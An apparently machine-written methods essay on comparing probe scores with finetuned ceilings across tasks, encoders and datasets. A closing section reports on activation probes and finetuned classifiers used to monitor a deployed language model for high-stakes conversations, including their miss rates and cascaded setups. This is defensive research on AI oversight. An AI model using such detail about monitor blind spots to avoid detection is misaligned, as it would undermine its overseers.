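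A learning curve over label counts can show whether a lack of data is lowering the ceiling. In Uddin and colleagues' results, ordinary finetuning gained 2.9 points from 64 to 128 labels, another 2.5 from 128 to 512, and only 1.4 from 512 to 8,192. A flat curve doesn't prove that the ceiling is good, because a poor learning rate can also keep scores down at every label count. Comparisons should also state how many labels each model had. The prompted probe with 64 labels is 1.5 percent below ordinary finetuning with 64 labels, but 8.6 percent below it with 8,192. The higher ceiling is a better estimate of the attainable score, but the gap then includes the benefit of the extra labels.

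If the probe still scores higher than the ceiling, the researcher should report the difference with its sign, such as +4.9 points on Kumar and colleagues' sketches. Rounding it down to zero or leaving out the dataset would hide that the ceiling failed. Unless the difference is due to chance, the finetuned model underestimates the attainable score. The result reflects how the finetuned model was trained more than how much information the encoder held before finetuning.

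## Comparing gaps across models, tasks and data

The gap between a probe's score and its ceiling is usually most informative when compared with another gap. Wu and colleagues compared two tasks on the same encoder, while other studies compare encoders or datasets. Two gaps can differ because of the pretrained vectors, but also because of the labels, the ceiling models or the data, so each kind of comparison needs different controls.

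### Between tasks

A comparison of tasks should use the same encoder, probe design and tuning effort for each task and, if possible, the same texts or images. Even then, the gap can differ between tasks that the vectors represent equally well, because some other properties of a task also affect it.

One of these is label noise. Suppose a probe scores 80 and its ceiling 95 on a task with two equally common labels. If a random 20 percent of the test labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of s scores 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s). The probe then scores 68 and the ceiling 77, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 9 and the relative drop from 16 to 12 percent, although neither model has changed. If the floor is the 50 percent accuracy of guessing, the probe recovers 67 percent of the headroom in both cases. Noise in the training labels is harder to correct for, because it can lower the scores of the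 probe and the finetuned model by different amounts.

Agreement between annotators is only a rough guide to the limit that noise sets on probe scores. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained linear probes to predict people's preferences between chatbot answers. On one dataset, HH-RLHF, the best probes scored about 60 to 62 percent. Annotators agree about 63 percent of the time there, and the paper concludes that the probes are close to the noise limit. But if all comparisons are equally hard and annotators judge independently, 63 percent agreement means that each annotator picks the more popular answer about 75.5 percent of the time (0.755² + 0.245² = 0.63). A predictor that always picked the more popular answer would then score 75.5 percent. The limit would be as low as 63 percent only if annotators were either unanimous or evenly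 split on every comparison. If a finetuned model scored 70 percent, that would show that noise was not what limited the probes.

Tasks with different classes have different guessing scores, so comparing them requires the guessing score as a floor as well as the finetuned model's score as a ceiling. The gap also varies with the number of labels, as Uddin and colleagues found. If one task has more training data, the researcher can reduce that data to match the amount in the other task.

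Similarity to pretraining is harder to control. *To Tune or Not to Tune?* (Peters, Ruder and Smith, 2019) compared frozen and finetuned versions of ELMo and BERT on seven datasets, five of which are in the table.

| | Named entities | Sentiment | Entailment | Paraphrase | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, frozen | 91.7 | 91.8 | 79.6 | 76.0 | 75.9 |
| ELMo, finetuned | 91.9 | 91.2 | 76.4 | 74.7 | 75.5 |
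| BERT, frozen | 92.2 | 93.0 | 84.6 | 78.1 | 82.9 |
| BERT, finetuned | 92.4 | 93.5 | 84.6 | 84.8 | 87.1 |

BERT gained most from finetuning on paraphrase and sentence similarity tasks. Peters and colleagues suggest that finetuning works well when the new task is similar to pretraining, and BERT's pretraining included judging whether one sentence follows another. ELMo's pretraining had no such task, and finetuning made it worse on sentence pairs. If they are right, similarity to pretraining can widen the gap, although one might expect a familiar task to need less finetuning.

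The evidence for this explanation is limited. ELMo and BERT also differ in architecture, and ELMo's reads words in sequence, which makes it harder to compare two sentences. Peters and colleagues measured only one kind of similarity, between the vocabulary of BERT's pretraining text and that of five genres of entailment data, and it did not correlate significantly with the benefit of finetuning. They also used large task-specific networks on top of the frozen encoders instead of linear probes, so these gaps are probably smaller than they would have been with linear probes.

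### Between models

To compare encoders, a researcher should use the same task, labels and test set, choose each encoder's probe from the same set of options, and tune each finetuned model equally well. The gap between the probe score and the ceiling can still be misleading, as an example with three invented encoders shows.

| Encoder | Probe | Ceiling | Absolute difference | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
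| A | 70 | 90 | −20 | 22% |
| B | 80 | 90 | −10 | 11% |
| C | 70 | 80 | −10 | 12.5% |

B and C both have half the gap of A. B's vectors are easier for a probe to use than A's, but C's are no better, and C's gap is smaller only because finetuning achieves less. Measuring all three encoders against a shared ceiling of 90 would show this difference, but it would rank them exactly as their probe scores do. The ceiling adds information about an encoder only when the researcher reports both the probe score and the finetuned score.

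*Could Giant Pretrained Image Models Extract Universal Representations?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports large differences of this kind between image encoders with the same basic design. The three in the table all learned from ImageNet's standard collection of photographs, one by predicting the images' labels, one by producing similar vectors for two views of the same image, and one by filling in hidden parts of images. The tests were finding objects in photographs (COCO, scored by average precision) and recognising human actions in videos (Kinetics, scored by accuracy).

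| Pretraining | COCO, frozen | COCO, finetuned | Kinetics, frozen | Kinetics, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image labels | 42.4 | 50.5 | 60.4 | 77.0 |
| Two views | 42.0 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 76.5 |
| Hidden parts (SimMIM) | 34.1 | 52.9 | 14.2 | 75.9 |

On COCO, SimMIM was the worst of the study's six encoders when frozen and the best when finetuned. Its gap was 10.7 points larger than that of the encoder trained on labels. Its lower frozen score accounts for 8.3 of those points and its higher finetuned score for the other 2.4. On Kinetics, SimMIM's relative drop was 81 percent, compared with 22 percent for the label-trained encoder. Their finetuned scores are about a point apart, so almost all of that difference comes from the frozen scores.

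Lin and colleagues conclude that SimMIM's output vectors do not capture high-level meaning, but the information may be there in a form that their classifiers use poorly. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* notes that pretraining like SimMIM's spreads information over an image's patches, whereas methods based on comparing views tend to gather it in one vector. *Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?* (2025) found that, for bird sounds, probes on averaged vectors from such encoders did poorly, even with a hidden layer, while probes that learned which positions to use did much better. As with captioners and CLIP, average pooling can therefore favour one kind of pretraining.

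Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) held the type of pretraining constant in *Growing to See*. They trained masked autoencoders, which also learn by filling in hidden parts of images. Some models had their full depth from the start. Others began with four layers and grew by copying either their last layers (Stacking) or their middle ones (MIDAS and LIDAS). The table gives ImageNet accuracy for the larger design after 500,000 training steps.

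| Pretraining | Linear probe | Finetuned | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full depth throughout | 75.12 | 86.79 | −11.67 |
| Stacking | 72.40 | 86.81 | −14.41 |
| MIDAS | 76.53 | 86.80 | −10.27 |
| LIDAS | 78.03 | 86.84 | −8.81 |

The probe scores span 5.6 points and the finetuned scores only 0.05, or about 25 of the 50,000 test images. The ceilings are practically the same, so LIDAS has the smallest gap because its probe score is the highest. LIDAS still led Stacking by about five points or more when the probes had one or two more layers, so the order doesn't depend on the probe being linear. It could still depend on pooling, because all of these probes used the same fixed summary of the image. The scores also come from a single seed.

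Longer pretraining can shrink the gap even while the ceiling rises. For the smaller design at full depth, increasing pretraining from 50,000 to 500,000 steps raised the finetuned score from 82.24 to 85.71 and the probe score from 60.28 to 75.18, so the gap fell from 22.0 to 10.5 points.

*Infra-Bench CLS* contains a case like encoder C. It tests whether models can identify airports, power plants and other infrastructure in satellite images, and scores them by macro-F1 over ten classes. The table includes every model the researchers could finetune.

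| Model | Linear probe | Finetuned | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.376 | 0.579 | 35% |
| SatlasPretrain S2 | 0.243 | 0.559 | 57% |
| OlmoEarth | 0.281 | 0.540 | 48% |
| Prithvi-EO-2.0 | 0.301 | 0.531 | 43% |
| SatlasPretrain S1 | 0.210 | 0.361 | 42% |
| CROMA | 0.291 | 0.341 | 15% |

CROMA has by far the smallest gap, but DINOv3 and Prithvi-EO-2.0 have better probe scores. CROMA's finetuned score is lower than the 0.392 of a ResNet-18, a much smaller network that the researchers trained from random weights. Since 0.392 is attainable, CROMA's finetuned score is too low to use as the ceiling. Using 0.392 instead raises CROMA's relative drop from 15 to 26 percent. CROMA may have been at a disadvantage because it received only 6 of the 12 colour bands it was designed for.

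SatlasPretrain S2 has the largest gap, even though its pretraining included labelled examples of eight of the ten kinds of infrastructure. This is further evidence that similarity between pretraining and the task doesn't guarantee a small gap. Pretraining on those labels may have made finetuning easier without making the classes easy to separate with a linear probe.

### Between datasets

Garg used a simulation where the attainable score is known to test whether an encoder's lower score on a second dataset means that its representation is worse there. Each example contains the results of several studies of one effect. The estimate from study i has a known sampling variance, σᵢ², and the true effect also varies between studies, with a hidden variance τ². A small transformer must combine the results into an overall estimate.

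The best method gives each study the weight 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so less noisy studies count more. To use these weights, the model needs to infer τ² from how widely the results scatter. Garg probed the model's vectors for τ² and for the logarithm of the total weight, log Σ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²). The floor uses only the sampling variances, and the ceiling uses everything the model receives.

Garg then changed the data so that sampling noise caused 71 percent of a result's variance in the median case, up from 31 percent. The table gives R² and the share of headroom recovered for the largest model.

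| | Total weight: original data | Total weight: shifted data | τ²: original data | τ²: shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Exact ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Share of headroom | 78% | 82% | 84% | 85% |

The shifted data contain less information about τ², which lowers the ceiling for any method. When studies are precise, widely scattered results show that the true effects differ, but the results of noisy studies would scatter anyway. Although the raw scores alone suggest that the representation got much worse, the probe's score fell about as much as one would expect if the vectors had kept the same share of the available information.

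The floor also rises, because the total weight depends less on τ² when sampling noise dominates. The higher floor accounts for 0.08 of the lost headroom and the lower ceiling for 0.35. When the probe target is τ² itself, the floor stays at zero because τ² cannot be predicted from the sampling variances. The recovered share still does not change.

The floor and ceiling both have to come from the shifted data. If Garg had kept the original ones, the share for the total weight would have appeared to fall from 78 to 48 percent. Subtracting a floor without dividing by the headroom would also have been misleading, because with linear probes the vectors' contribution beyond the sampling variances fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom halved as well.

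Although the share stayed stable, the model's prediction error rose 12- to 15-fold. It had been within 3 percent of the error of an ideal method that knows τ², but became 2.1 to 2.6 times that method's error. Some of this excess over the ideal method is unavoidable, because τ² became harder to infer. The model may also have used the information in its vectors less well, which a probe can't show.

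With real data, a researcher can replace the exact ceiling with a finetuned one by finetuning a model on each dataset. Kumar and colleagues found that finetuning can be especially harmful under distribution shift, so a model finetuned only on the original data would be a poor ceiling for the shifted data.

### Fewer labels

Two versions of a dataset can also differ only in size. *Infra-Bench CLS* repeated its training with 30 percent of the labels and the same test images. DINOv3's probe score fell from 0.376 to 0.346 and its finetuned score from 0.579 to 0.525. The relative gap between the two scores hardly changed, from 35 percent with all the labels to 34 percent with the smaller set.

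The paper's figures do not clearly support its claim that finetuning preserved more of the models' performance than probing did. Linear probes on the pretrained models lost 5 to 18 percent of their scores, and the four best finetuned models lost 9 to 18 percent. The 27 percent loss that the paper at one point attributes to finetuned models is that of the ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

That network's score fell from 0.392 to 0.287, so finetuned DINOv3's lead over it grew from 0.187 to 0.238. Pretraining seems to contribute more to the ceiling when labels are scarce, although DINOv3 is also a much larger network. The study's standard deviations understate the uncertainty because every seed used the same 30 percent of the labels.

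### Do probe scores predict finetuned scores?

Finetuning many models takes a lot of computing, so a probe that predicted the results would be useful. In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) tried this with 25 language models. They probed each of the 12 layers for seven properties, such as a sentence's tense and whether its subject is singular or plural, then used the scores to predict finetuned accuracy on six GLUE tasks. Three probe scores were enough to reduce the prediction error by 42 to 81 percent compared with using random numbers. Probing took about two hours of computing for the full set of tasks, compared with 30 for finetuning.

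The reduction is probably overstated. For each task, Zhu and colleagues chose the best three of 84 scores, out of 95,284 possible combinations, and they had only 25 models to test them on. The random baseline involved no such search. When they avoided the search by using all 12 layers for a single property, the average reduction was 38 to 43 percent, and most properties barely helped to predict one of the entailment tasks. Twenty of the models were also damaged copies of four others, made by further training on scrambled text. This damage could easily lower probe scores and finetuned scores together, so the results may not extend to choosing between good models.

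Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, report a stronger relationship, but between tasks on the same model. They took 70 relations, such as that between a place and its continent, and gave each answer an arbitrary new name, so Europe might become "crab". They finetuned a language model to answer "crab" for Paris and other European places, then tested it on places left out of training. They also used a linear probe to measure how easily the original answers could be read from the pretrained vectors. Renaming the classes makes no difference to a linear probe, so comparing its score with the finetuned model's is close to comparing a probe with its own ceiling.

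In each of 11 models, probe scores and finetuned scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 across the relations. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, the numbers of answers and training examples, and how common the subjects were in pretraining text. The finetuned models' mistakes also resembled the probe's. Their wrong answers were among the probe's top three 21.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent when the researchers shuffled the errors between subjects.

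This seems to conflict with the results for the masked autoencoders, whose probe scores barely predicted their finetuned scores. *Evolved Hierarchical Masking for Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) also describes the two as "somewhat uncorrelated" for such encoders. The amount of labelled data may explain some of the difference. ImageNet has more than a million labelled training images, enough for finetuning to make up for weaknesses in the pretrained vectors. A language model that has seen a few examples of "crab" has to rely on what it already represents about Europe. The range of scores also matters, because large differences between relations are easier to predict than a 0.05-point difference between encoders.

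A strong correlation is also a problem for the ceiling. If finetuning succeeds only where the property was already easy to read from the pretrained vectors, a poorly represented property will have both a low probe score and a low ceiling. The gap could then be small whether the property is represented well or poorly. The ceiling depends less on the pretrained vectors when there are enough labels to learn the task from.

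### Probes and finetuned classifiers as monitors

The gap means something different when the probe is used to monitor a deployed model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations, such as requests for medical advice, that could lead to serious harm. Their main probes read one layer of the language model Llama-3.3-70B. They compared these probes with smaller models finetuned as classifiers and with models only prompted to classify the conversations. All the test data came from different sources than the training data.

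The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, similar to classifiers with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They did better than a finetuned 12-billion-parameter model but slightly worse than a finetuned 8-billion-parameter one. Neither finetuned model is a ceiling for the probes, because neither is a finetuned copy of the 70-billion-parameter model whose vectors the probes use. The comparison helps someone choose a monitor, but it doesn't show how much of the task can be done from those vectors.

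At a threshold where 1 percent of harmless conversations raised an alarm, the best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55 percent. In 100,000 conversations of which 1,000 were high-stakes, the probe would miss 120 more than the language model, and both would raise 990 false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful a miss is and how much more the better monitor costs to run. A probe that weights tokens by attention needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a classifier with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion. The probe's figure assumes that the large model whose vectors it reads is already running to answer the user. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the same saving as central to proposals for misuse monitors that need little compute.

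An operator can combine a probe with another monitor. McKenzie and colleagues ran the probe on every conversation, sent only those with the least certain probe scores to a second classifier, and averaged the two scores. Sending 40 percent of the conversations to the finetuned 8-billion-parameter model worked as well as running that model on all of them. A probe can therefore be worth using even where a finetuned classifier outperforms it.
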